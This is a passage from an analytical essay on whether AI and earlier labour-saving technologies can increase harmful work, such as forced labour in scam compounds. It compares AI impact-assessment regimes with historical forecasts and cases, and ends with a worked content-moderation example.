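In April 2025 UNODC's acting regional representative, Benedikt Hofmann, described the gangs' expansion beyond South-East Asia as partly natural growth and partly a hedge against further disruption. The arrests in Sri Lanka and Vietnam fit the hedging explanation. After the raid on KK Park, Frontline doubted that Myanmar's crackdown would be deep or lasting, and the new compounds found by mid-2026 support that doubt.

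In December 2025, Gressel and colleagues made the most specific forecast about labour. They expect AI will eventually run the first two stages without people, while skilled staff continue to take the money. They also expect raids to make forced labour less practical. They gave no date, so nobody can yet prove the forecast wrong. It would look doubtful if, several years after AI became cheaper than captive labour, gangs were still filling compounds with captives to hold conversations.

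## What AI impact assessments ask, and how accurate assessments have been

Public bodies and some companies increasingly have to assess the effects of their AI. To foresee a reversal like those described so far, an assessor would need to consider whether cheaper work will lead to more output, which steps people will still do by hand, what will happen to workers outside the organisation, and whether the system could make armed conflict more likely or larger. But existing laws and questionnaires mostly concern the people a system makes decisions about.

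### The European Union's rights assessment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 27 requires some deployers (organisations that use such systems) to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using them. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

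*Article 27*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often; which groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them; how people will oversee it; and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer must send the results to a national regulator and update them when they go out of date.

Most private employers have no such duty. A warehouse company that uses AI to allocate tasks to its workers is using a high-risk system, but it needs no rights assessment unless it provides a public service.

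The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products. Article 27 covers only stand-alone systems, so the first compulsory assessments are due in December 2027.

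The same law lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This saves paperwork, but data protection assessments mainly concern the people whose data the system processes, and those people seldom include workers further down a supply chain.

The EU's AI Office must also write a template questionnaire, which will probably determine what most deployers consider. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that many organisations that develop, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. The agency has asked for clear and consistent guidance. If the template leaves out output and outside workers, few deployers are likely to raise them.

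### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they automate administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit. They complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publish the result and review it on a schedule.

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department manages it. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, of which 55 concern data and 52 concern impact. The percentage of risk points a project scores places it at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for managing risk can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, "high impact". The deduction lowers its score to 45%, which is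 Level II, "moderate impact".

A department that does not know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option, so ignorance of a risk makes a project look safer and unexpected harm harder to catch. According to the guidance, risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development, and regular reviews are meant to pick up what the first assessment missed.

Most questions in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment concern clients, the people a department makes decisions about. One question, as worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), covers major effects on staff, "either in terms of their numbers or their roles". Departments also report whether they consulted unions and whether a backlog is among their reasons for automating. No question covers workers elsewhere, or whether faster decisions will lead to more cases.

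The omission could matter even for routine office work. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an Employment Insurance system, the department expects the AI model to reduce a backlog of recalculations and ease its officers' workload. That forecast assumes the number of recalculations will not grow. If better sorting led the department to reopen more old claims, the officers could end up as busy as before.

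### Two voluntary methods

In May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on AI impact assessment. ISO (2025) describes it as guidance on assessing how AI systems and their foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and society. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can follow the standard, and can choose at which stages of a system's life to do so.

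The final draft of ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025) has headings for people directly affected, "other relevant interested parties" and "reasonably foreseeable impacts". An assessor could record a rise in demand for supply-chain labour under these. But output, prices and outside labour have no headings of their own, so whether an assessment includes them depends largely on whether the assessor thinks of them.

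The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a more detailed method called HUDERIA. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is for public bodies and private companies, and covers the effects a system may have on anyone's human rights, on democracy and on the rule of law. Users first look for risk factors in the system and its setting. They can then consult the people affected, judge how serious, widespread, reversible and probable each harm is, and plan what to do about it. They should repeat the process as the system or its surroundings change.

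HUDERIA's list of possible harms warns that using AI to automate supply chains "might inadvertently increase the demand for cheap labour, including child labour" in some sectors. It gives no method for working out when this would happen, but it alerts assessors to the possibility. The list also includes traffickers using AI-generated content to lure victims. HUDERIA asks users to consider whether a system could add to wider harm when others deploy similar systems at the same time.

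The method gives less attention to data labellers. It covers them mainly as a possible source of bias in the data, and refers once, briefly, to unfair labour practices affecting "people working on AI".

To avoid burdening low-risk projects, HUDERIA lets a team stop after the first step if significant harm seems unlikely. The question about similar systems comes later, so a tool that looks harmless by itself could pass the first step without anyone considering what would happen if a whole industry adopted it.

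### What AI developers publish

AI companies publish some research on their products' economic effects. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. Since February 2025 Anthropic has published an Economic Index that sorts conversations with its Claude models by the work task involved. Such studies show where AI could be used or is already used, but not how much more of a product people would buy if its price fell.

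The Index's January 2026 report did examine the work left over. It removed the tasks that people already use Claude for from each occupation, and found that the remaining tasks needed less education on average. Travel agents, for example, would stop planning complicated trips but keep selling tickets and collecting payments. This is a good starting point for finding manual steps that remain, but it does not estimate how many more trips people would book, or therefore how many tickets agents would have to sell.

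Companies also assess their models for severe risks. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks since August 2025, and California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a gradual rise in forced labour at hundreds of sites would not qualify, however many people it harmed.

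OpenAI once commissioned a forecast of a second-order effect. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked expert forecasters how the release might speed up competition between AI developers. They thought that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI did not wait, so nobody could test their prediction about the delay.

### How the instruments compare

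The table shows how far each instrument covers the four subjects. The entries for ISO/IEC 42005 are based on the headings of the final draft, and those for Canada on the 2024 wording.

| Instrument | Growth in output | Remaining manual steps | Workers outside the organisation | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | No, only how often the deployer will use the system | Only human oversight of the system | Not named, but could count as an affected group | No |
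| Canada's questionnaire | No, only the share of clients covered | Partly, through staff numbers and roles | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | No heading | No heading | Possibly, as "other relevant interested parties" | No heading |
| HUDERIA | Partly, through the combined effect of similar systems | Partly, through stress and safety of operators | Yes, including child labour | No |
| Developers' economic reports | Seldom | Partly, through the tasks left over | Seldom | No |
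| Developers' safety frameworks | No | No | No | Partly, through weapons and cyberattacks |

Conflict is missing from these assessments partly because lawmakers excluded it. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence, and HUDERIA's list of sectors omits it. The Canadian directive concerns administrative decisions, and its original 2019 version exempted national security systems. A defence ministry could still choose to follow the ISO standard.

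States have a separate duty under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. This review does not require them to consider whether having the weapon would make them fight more often.

### Why one deployer cannot see a price change

Better questions would solve only part of the problem. Suppose 200 equal-sized firms make the same product, the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, and an AI system lets each firm double its output. If one firm adopts it, total output rises by 0.5% and the price falls by about 0.3%. If all 200 adopt it, total output doubles, the price falls by 37%, and if a supplier's workers still make one component by hand, demand for their labour also doubles.

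Each of the 200 firms could honestly and correctly report that its own system would barely affect the price or the suppliers, but that conclusion would be wrong for the industry as a whole. Article 27 could spread the error because it lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case.

A single firm also does not know what its competitors plan to do and has no right to inspect their suppliers. Armies face the same uncertainty, since the number of soldiers they need depends on how their opponents respond. A firm that did foresee harm to another firm's workers would have little commercial reason to publish its findings.

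### Assessing whole sectors

A government could assess all 200 firms together. It can collect figures on prices, output and hours that competitors would not share with one another, and repeat the assessment every year. Some governments already include rebound in their forecasts. In 2012, American regulators assumed a rebound of 10% when they set fuel standards for cars.

British road planners learned to do something similar. They had generally assumed that a new road would only redistribute existing traffic, but a government advisory committee concluded in 1994 that roads could also create traffic, and official appraisals began to allow for this. In 1996 the transport researcher Phil Goodwin used repeated measurements to give planners a usable estimate, which was that an average road improvement added 10% to traffic in the short term and 20% in the long term.

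But official figures can also become political. When American regulators weakened fuel standards in 2020, they assumed a rebound of 20%, which made strict standards look less worthwhile. Courts can narrow what an assessment must cover. American environmental rules issued in 1978 covered "growth inducing effects", but in May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency approving an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage.

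The broadest official studies of AI and work still measure only exposure. In 2025 the International Labour Organization estimated that one worker in four worldwide was in an occupation that generative AI could affect to some degree. To forecast labour demand from such estimates, a ministry would need price elasticities that researchers have hardly begun to measure. It would also need information from other countries, because the remaining manual work may be done abroad.

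Import rules can cover some of those workers. From December 2027 the EU will ban products made with forced labour. But investigators can act only once the forced labour exists, and the ban does not apply to online services such as data labelling.

### How accurate environmental assessments were

There is no evidence on the accuracy of AI impact assessments comparable to that on environmental impact statements, and the EU's compulsory AI assessments have not begun. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to publish an environmental impact statement before approving a project that could seriously harm the environment, such as a dam or a motorway. Many other countries have similar rules. A few researchers later checked the statements' predictions against what happened.

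| Audit | Forecasts checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Bisset, Britain, 1984 | 77, from four projects | 57 probably accurate |
| Paul Culhane, United States, 1987 | 239, from 29 statements | About 30% close to the outcome, few clearly wrong |
| Ralf Buckley, Australia, 1991 | Over 300 | Average accuracy of 44% for important numerical forecasts |

These results measure different things. Bisset and Culhane judged whether outcomes broadly matched forecasts, many of which were vague and hard to prove wrong, such as a statement that noise "may increase". Buckley compared predicted and actual amounts, so a forecast of 50 tonnes of pollution scores 50% whether the true figure is 100 tonnes or 25. Buckley's average of 44% therefore means that forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about two.

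Buckley found that the forecasts had an average accuracy of 33% when the harm turned out worse than predicted, compared with 53% when it was no worse than predicted. Reversals fall into the first group, because their harm is by definition worse than people expected.

Researchers could not check most forecasts. Fewer than a tenth of the 791 predictions from the four projects Bisset studied could be tested. Buckley found adequate monitoring data for about 3% of up to 1,000 Australian environmental impact statements. Those data came mainly from large and controversial projects, which may have had unusually careful assessments or unusually difficult problems, so the results do not establish how accurate the average statement was.

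Transport forecasts are a closer parallel to AI, because planners have to predict how people will respond to a new service. In 2005 Bent Flyvbjerg and co-authors compared forecast and actual demand for 210 road and rail projects in 14 countries. On average, new railways carried about half as many passengers as forecast. Road traffic was higher than forecast on average, and for half of the roads it differed from the forecast by more than 20%. Some of the error in the railway forecasts may have been deliberate, because promoters have a reason to exaggerate demand. Even so, people assessing AI have to predict demand for services that have barely existed, without the decades of experience that planners had with roads and railways.

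Together, these audits suggest that assessors can often predict the direction of a change but are frequently wrong about its size. They contain little evidence on how well assessors predict timing, because most statements gave no date by which an effect should appear.

### Looking back at forecasts about the telephone

Environmental statements predict the effects of one project at one site, whereas *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) examined predictions about an entire technology. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his team collected forecasts made between 1876 and 1940 and compared them with what happened. Such a study, called a retrospective technology assessment, shows what people could foresee with the information they had. The team drew its main conclusions from how people had reasoned, not from a single accuracy rate.

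The best forecasters combined technical knowledge with an estimate of what people would pay for. In 1878, when most telephones linked only two places, Alexander Graham Bell told investors that wires would one day connect homes, shops and factories through a central office, and that further lines would join cities. This forecast was also a business plan, which Bell's successors spent decades carrying out, whereas an outside assessor can't make a prediction come true in this way.

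Pool also found that the telephone had opposite effects on cities. It made skyscrapers practical, because offices no longer needed messengers constantly riding the lifts. It also let firms and families move to the suburbs while staying in touch with the centre. Someone could have predicted either effect correctly and still been wrong about whether cities would become denser overall. Similarly, someone could correctly predict that AI will remove one kind of work and still miss the growth of another.

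### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced about 750 reports. It could study entire sectors, and it sometimes covered subjects that today's questionnaires leave out. Its 1985 report on office automation had chapters on clerical work done at home and on data entry sent abroad. In 1987 it published a report on employers' use of computers to monitor workers. An official assessment of AI could therefore have looked for outsourced labelling and closer supervision with existing methods.

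The accuracy of OTA's forecasts is harder to judge. Nobody seems to have scored a representative sample of them, and the reports usually set out several policy options instead of making a single prediction. Critics complained that many of the studies took too long to influence legislation. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, so it had no successor to check its assessments, such as those of office automation, against later events.

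### Can people or language models anticipate AI harms?

Several recent experiments have tested ways to help people think of possible harms. They nearly always measure how many harms people or models list, how varied the harms are, or how plausible they seem.

In 2023 Zana Buçinca and co-authors built a tool called AHA!, which describes how an AI system might fail and then has crowd workers and a language model complete the story. It produced 4,113 examples of harm for five imagined uses of AI. In 2024 Jimin Mun and co-authors asked 295 people to imagine future uses of AI and the harm that could come from developing or not developing them. The same year, researchers at Google and the Georgia Institute of Technology tested Farsight, a tool that suggests possible harms of an AI application to the people building it. The 42 participants became better at identifying harms on their own.

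Mowafak Allaham and co-authors looked for gaps in the harms that language models suggest by training a small model on harms reported by 266 news outlets in 30 countries. The small model covered some types of harm that GPT-4 tended to miss, which suggests that a powerful general model can produce a long list of harms and still leave out some types. The researchers judged the results on qualities such as relevance and plausibility, without checking whether the harms later occurred.

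A longer list of possible harms is not necessarily a better forecast. Suppose a new system will cause ten serious harms. A person lists 20 possible harms, including four of the ten, while a model lists 400, including eight. The model's list contains twice as many real harms, but only 2% of its entries are right, compared with 20% of the person's. An organisation that can investigate only 20 possibilities would do better with the person's list unless the model also ranks its suggestions well.

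Other studies measure forecasting accuracy, though not for social harm. In a 2022 tournament, 89 people with excellent forecasting records and 80 experts forecast long-term risks to humanity. A 2025 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The skilled forecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Anyone who underestimates AI progress in the same way will also misjudge when a remaining manual step will disappear.

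People can misjudge even a tool's direct effect, and an assessor who does so has little chance of predicting the rebound. In early 2025 the research organisation METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on 246 programming tasks carried out by 16 experienced software developers. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and AI experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. METR reported in February 2026 that newer tools probably do speed up such work, so the result is out of date as a measure of AI, but it still shows that informed people can get the direction of an effect wrong.

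Language models have become good forecasters of short-term events. ForecastBench tests them on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so a model can't have learned the outcome in training. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, so lower is better. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the most skilled human forecasters scored 0.081. ForecastBench's researchers projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. But most of the questions concern markets, politics and similar events over days to months. A model could do well on them and still fail to predict a change in forced labour that takes ten years to appear.

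In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of several hundred experts who regularly forecast AI's progress and its effects on society. The questions include how many American working hours will involve generative AI by 2030. As the forecast dates pass, the institute will be able to compare the forecasts with the outcomes, a direct test of foresight that none of the list-making experiments can provide.

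## Which reversals could have been foreseen

An assessor can check whether a new AI system shares the features that mattered in the case of the cotton gin, but cannot assume that it will repeat that history. The last column of the table grades how foreseeable the direction, size and timing of the main effect were, in that order.

| Case | What the technology took over | Remaining manual step | How demand responded | Workers' power to refuse | Predictions at the time | Foreseeable? |
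|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton gin | Cleaning cotton | Planting, hoeing and picking | Output rose sixty-fold from 1800 to 1860, partly because of British demand | None for enslaved people | Whitney: no class of people would lose work | Yes / no / start only |
| Efficient steam engines | Part of the coal needed for each task | Cutting coal | British output roughly tripled from 1864 to 1913 | Limited by criminal penalties until 1875 | Jevons: three or four times as much coal within 50 years | Yes / roughly / not the end |
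| Miners' safety lamp | Keeping the flame away from gas | Cutting coal in gassy seams | Owners opened seams they could not work before | Weak, under yearly bonds | A Whitehaven correspondent: "absolute security" | New danger yes, total deaths no / no / start only |
| Rapid-fire guns | Much of the firing | Holding ground | Rivals got the same guns, and armies grew for other reasons | Little for conscripts | Gatling: smaller armies. Bloch: stalemate between armies of millions | Yes, by 1898 / roughly / no |
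| Household appliances | The heaviest chores | Running the machines, shopping, childcare | Standards rose and machines replaced paid help | Limited by what families expected | Edison and the Ladies' Home Journal: much more free time | Partly / no / no |
| Power loom | Weaving by hand | Minding looms in factories | More cloth, without more hand weaving | Free to leave, with few alternatives | Stockport weavers: loss of their livelihood | Yes / no / no |
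| Cotton picker | Picking by hand | Thinning and weeding, for a time | Too little extra demand to save the jobs | Weak until wartime jobs appeared | Newspapers in 1935: mass displacement | Yes / no / no |
| AI labelling and moderation | Routine sorting of text and images | Labelling, and judging doubtful posts | Work grew at first and is now moving both ways | Free to leave, often with poor alternatives | Gray and Suri: each advance creates new tasks | Yes / no / pattern only |
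| Scam compounds | Translating and drafting messages | Keeping up conversations | Losses at least tripled in two years | None for captives | UNODC: more fraud. Gressel and colleagues: eventually fewer captives | Too early to grade |

The reversal with appliances was partly foreseeable. General Electric's advertisement was a clue that housewives would take over the maid's work, but nobody could have known how far standards of cleanliness would rise.

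### What the cases share and where they differ

In every case where the work grew or failed to shrink, people still had to do the next step, and someone else usually decided how to use the saving. Housewives are a partial exception, because they set some of the higher standards themselves.

The saving led to more work in different ways. Cotton and coal followed the two-step example, in which lower costs lead to more output. The lamp reduced danger rather than cost, and owners reopened workings that had been closed as too dangerous. Armies with better guns could not send soldiers home, because their opponents had the same guns. In housework, families raised their standards. The price elasticity of demand would have helped an assessor with cotton and coal, but would have been little help with guns or laundry.

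Fewer of these cases are proven reversals than is commonly believed. Historians dispute how much of slavery's growth the cotton gin caused, the evidence that the miners' safety lamp increased total deaths is weak, machine guns did not create mass armies, and the time women spent on housework fell slightly. The cases are better evidence that expected savings can disappear than that labour-saving technology usually backfires.

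The direction and start of an effect were easier to foresee than its size and end. The end depended on things that did not exist yet, such as a working cotton picker, a substitute for coal or a law against slavery.

### Hindsight and remembered cases

Anyone who grades old predictions already knows what happened, which makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975 in experiments reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. Others also read that one outcome had happened, which was false for most of them. The table gives the average estimates for the war.

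| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students therefore thought the same facts pointed to whichever ending they had read. Across all versions of the experiment, all 24 reported outcomes seemed more likely to students who believed they had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points, when Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and to 8.7 points when they guessed the answers of other students who did not know it.

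Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a successful attempt from 2021 with 890 participants and failed ones from 2024 and 2025. But *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reports that researchers have also found the bias in judgements about labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses.

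It is less certain that anyone could have foreseen slavery's survival after 1793 than that they could have foreseen planters growing more cotton, because a historian could easily have explained the opposite outcome. If slavery had faded away, the historian could have pointed out that tobacco was exhausting the soil, that Massachusetts had abolished slavery, and that Ellsworth had argued that a growing population would make free labour plentiful.

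The most reliable grades are those backed by a prediction written down beforehand, as with Jevons, Bloch and the Stockport weavers. No such prediction is known for the gin or the lamp, so hindsight may have made their grades too generous. Hindsight can also make assessors overconfident about new technology. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who find the past unsurprising may often be surprised by the future.

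The proportion of reversals in the table also can't be used to estimate how common they are. People remember the gin and Jevons's coal because the outcomes were surprising, while few write about machines that saved labour and caused no trouble. The power loom and the cotton picker were included as contrasts.

A checklist drawn from the historical cases could catch most dangerous systems and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new systems will cause a reversal, and that a checklist flags 18 of them along with a tenth of the other 980. Of its 116 alarms, 98 would be false. Researchers can use famous reversals to test whether the checklist catches most dangerous systems, but they need ordinary machines to measure how often it flags harmless ones. They would have to choose a sample before looking up the results, for example every farm machine patented in one decade.

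### Was ignorance the obstacle?

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton listed reasons why deliberate actions have unanticipated consequences. One reason was ignorance. Nobody in 1793 could have known about the cotton seeds that Burling would bring from Mexico in 1806. Another was error, including the assumption that what held in one situation will hold in the next. Ellsworth made this mistake when he expected the whole country to follow Connecticut.

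Merton also argued that people can want an immediate result so much that they disregard what follows, which fits the mine owners' interest in gassy coal. He argued too that some values require people to act whatever the consequences. This may partly fit housework, if women felt a duty to use a faster machine to keep a cleaner home.

Finally, Merton pointed out that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes and so turn out wrong. Bloch hoped in vain that his forecast of a ruinous war would prevent it. The Rust brothers also tried to prevent what they forecast. Before their machine was on general sale, John Rust told Time that 75% of workers in sharecropping areas would lose their jobs if the brothers marketed it like past inventions, and that they were unwilling to let this happen.

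Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, but many people now say "unintended", which has a different meaning. Mine owners did not intend to kill miners, but they knew the newly opened seams contained gas. Calling such deaths "unintended consequences" can make an accepted risk sound unforeseeable. *Unintended by Design* argues that people who design and discuss technology use the phrase to dismiss ethical and political concerns.

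In the cases with the most coercion or danger, the people best placed to see the effect often gained from it. Planters profited from more cotton and mine owners from more coal, and the scam gangs can measure how much money each captive brings in. The obstacle was different with guns, because a general could foresee that both sides would keep large armies but could not safely reduce his own.

People have also been quicker to warn publicly about machines that remove work than about machines that create bad work. The handloom weavers petitioned Parliament, and southern newspapers attacked the cotton picker long before it was on general sale, but no comparable outcry about the cotton gin is known. The Rusts demonstrated their picker to the press on 31 August 1936, according to the University of Memphis Libraries' *Rust cotton picker, Mississippi, 1936* (2021). In Time's *Picker Problems*, the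 manager of the world's largest cotton plantation called a successful picker the "death knell" for tenants, and a Memphis political boss predicted that Tennessee could pass a law against it.

This difference is understandable, though a few cases are not enough to show that it is general. Employers and politicians may fear mass unemployment, while people subjected to extra forced labour can seldom publish their views. An assessor who relies on public consultation will therefore tend to hear more about lost jobs than about a growing number of captives abroad.

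David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, gave another reason why foresight so often fails to prevent harm. He argued in 1980 that people can still control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He used the car as an example. Its design was easy to change in 1908, but nobody could predict its effects on air quality and society (Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that, by the time the risks are clear, groups with an interest in the technology obstruct control.

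The cotton gin does not fit this dilemma well. The direction of its effect was foreseeable early, but control was already difficult because slaveholders had political power before Whitney arrived. Slavery, the institution that made the gin dangerous, was already established. Similarly, the scam compounds had guards and locked gates before they began using AI.

Collingridge concluded that people should keep several options open and prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, so people need some forecast of the harm to decide how much of it to pay for. Croy also argues that foresight comes in degrees. In 1990, for example, people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. Grading the direction, size and timing of an effect separately follows the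 same idea. An assessor who knows only the likely direction can still decide what to measure and which commitments to avoid.

### Questions for an assessor

The existing questionnaires mostly leave out growth in output and workers outside the organisation. The questions below cover those gaps.

| Question | Cases that support it |
|---|---|
| Which step will people still do, and does each extra unit of output need more of it? | Cotton gin, henequen rasper, early spinning machines. AI labelling is a contrast, because one set of labels can serve millions of users |
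| What do cost, danger or lack of skill now prevent, and who would do it if the obstacle disappeared? | Savery's steam engine, safety lamp, translation in scam compounds |
| Who decides how to use the saving, and will rivals or rising standards use it up? | Rapid-fire guns, household appliances, office AI |
| Can the people doing the remaining step refuse it or leave, and could someone take away their alternatives? | Cotton gin, Egypt, Yucatán, scam compounds |
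| Who does this work outside the organisation or abroad? | American reapers and Mexican henequen, moderators in Kenya |
| What could automate the remaining step, and who would have a reason to pay for it? | Power loom, cotton picker |

The first three questions concern whether the remaining work will grow. The fourth is whether extra work would harm the people who do it, which distinguishes a cotton plantation from a software firm. Dangerous work can harm workers even when they are free to leave.

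The last question is how long the harm might last. Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that weavers' high earnings in the 1790s made the power loom profitable to develop, because each hour it saved was worth more. Low pay has the opposite effect, as it did in cotton picking. But picking also stayed manual for so long because it was technically difficult to mechanise. Many people tried, and Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 patents for harvesting schemes over about a century.

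### An invented example: reviewing doubtful posts

A hypothetical social network carries 100 million posts a day. Users report 0.2% of them, or 200,000, and each human reviewer checks 400 a day, so the company needs 500 reviewers. It then replaces the queue of user reports with an AI filter that scans every post, settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to reviewers. The company expects the filter to pass on 0.1% of posts, so it expects to need only 250 reviewers.

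An assessor using the list would notice that every additional doubtful post needs a human reviewer. The filter also lets the company check posts that nobody reported, and cheaper moderation might encourage it to expand into more languages. The company decides how doubtful a post must be to go to a reviewer, and public pressure may push it to check more. If a contractor abroad employs the reviewers, an assessment limited to the company's own staff would leave them out.

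The next table gives low, middle and high assumptions for three years later. In the high case, AI makes posts so easy to write that their number triples, and the remaining decisions are harder, so each takes longer. The comparison without the filter assumes that users still report 0.2% of posts and that reviewers work at the old speed.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts a day | 110 million | 150 million | 300 million |
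| Share the filter passes to people | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Posts each reviewer checks a day | 400 | 350 | 300 |
| Reviewers needed with the filter | 138 | 429 | 3,000 |
| Reviewers needed without the filter | 550 | 750 | 1,500 |

The result ranges from about a quarter of the original workforce to six times its size. This range is too wide to forecast staff numbers, or even whether they would rise or fall. In the high case, the workforce grows by 2,500, but 1,000 of those additional reviewers would have been needed even without the filter because the number of posts grew. If cheaper moderation caused some of the growth in posts, the filter would be responsible for more of the increase in reviewers.

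In the middle case, the filter could cut the number of jobs and still increase the most harmful part of the work, which would be a reversal without a backfire. Suppose 10% of the posts reviewers checked before the filter were distressing, and the share rises to 25% because the filter now handles most of the harmless ones. Reviewers together would then see 37,500 distressing posts a day instead of 30,000, and each would see about 87 instead of 40.

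The assessor can also calculate when the filter would stop saving labour. With 150 million posts a day and 350 checks per reviewer, this happens when the filter sends more than 0.175% of posts to reviewers. The company could measure that share within weeks. Until it had the results, it could limit each reviewer's exposure to distressing material and keep the old system available. These steps follow Collingridge's advice and don't require an exact forecast.

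### Would the list have raised false alarms?

The power loom and the cotton picker are only a limited test of the list, because it was written with their outcomes already known. They can still reveal obvious faults in it.

A careless assessor would have raised a false alarm about the mechanical cotton picker. In the late 1940s, people still thinned and weeded much of the South's cotton by hand, and many of them had little bargaining power. If cheaper picking had led growers to plant much more cotton, this work would have increased, as field work did after the cotton gin.

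But cheaper cotton no longer raised demand as much as it once had. In the early nineteenth century, the average adult had only one set of clothing, while most people had full closets by the mid-twentieth, according to VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*. American growers also faced competition from synthetic fibres and cheaper foreign cotton. Heinicke and Grove note that this competition was already a concern in 1947. Federal programmes then reduced planting further. In 1958, growers in Georgia planted only 43% of the cotton acreage the government allowed them.

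An assessor could have discovered most of this, though not the later acreage limits, by asking what high costs were still preventing. Asking whether manual steps were being automated would also have helped. In the 1930s, Time's *Rubber-Tired Hoe* reported that the maker of a cotton-thinning machine was already working at full capacity. Finding a manual step and assuming that demand for it must grow would therefore have caused the false alarm.

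An assessor applying the list to the power loom would have warned of more work minding looms in factories, where employment did grow, and more cotton picking by enslaved people in the United States. Both warnings would have been reasonable, although demand for cloth also rose for other reasons. The assessor would not have predicted more hand weaving, because the machine took over that step.

The list would still have missed the loss that the Stockport weavers described in their petition, because it is used to identify people whose work will grow, and the weavers' work was about to disappear. An assessor therefore also has to ask what will happen to the people whose step the machine takes over, and whether they have other work to go to.
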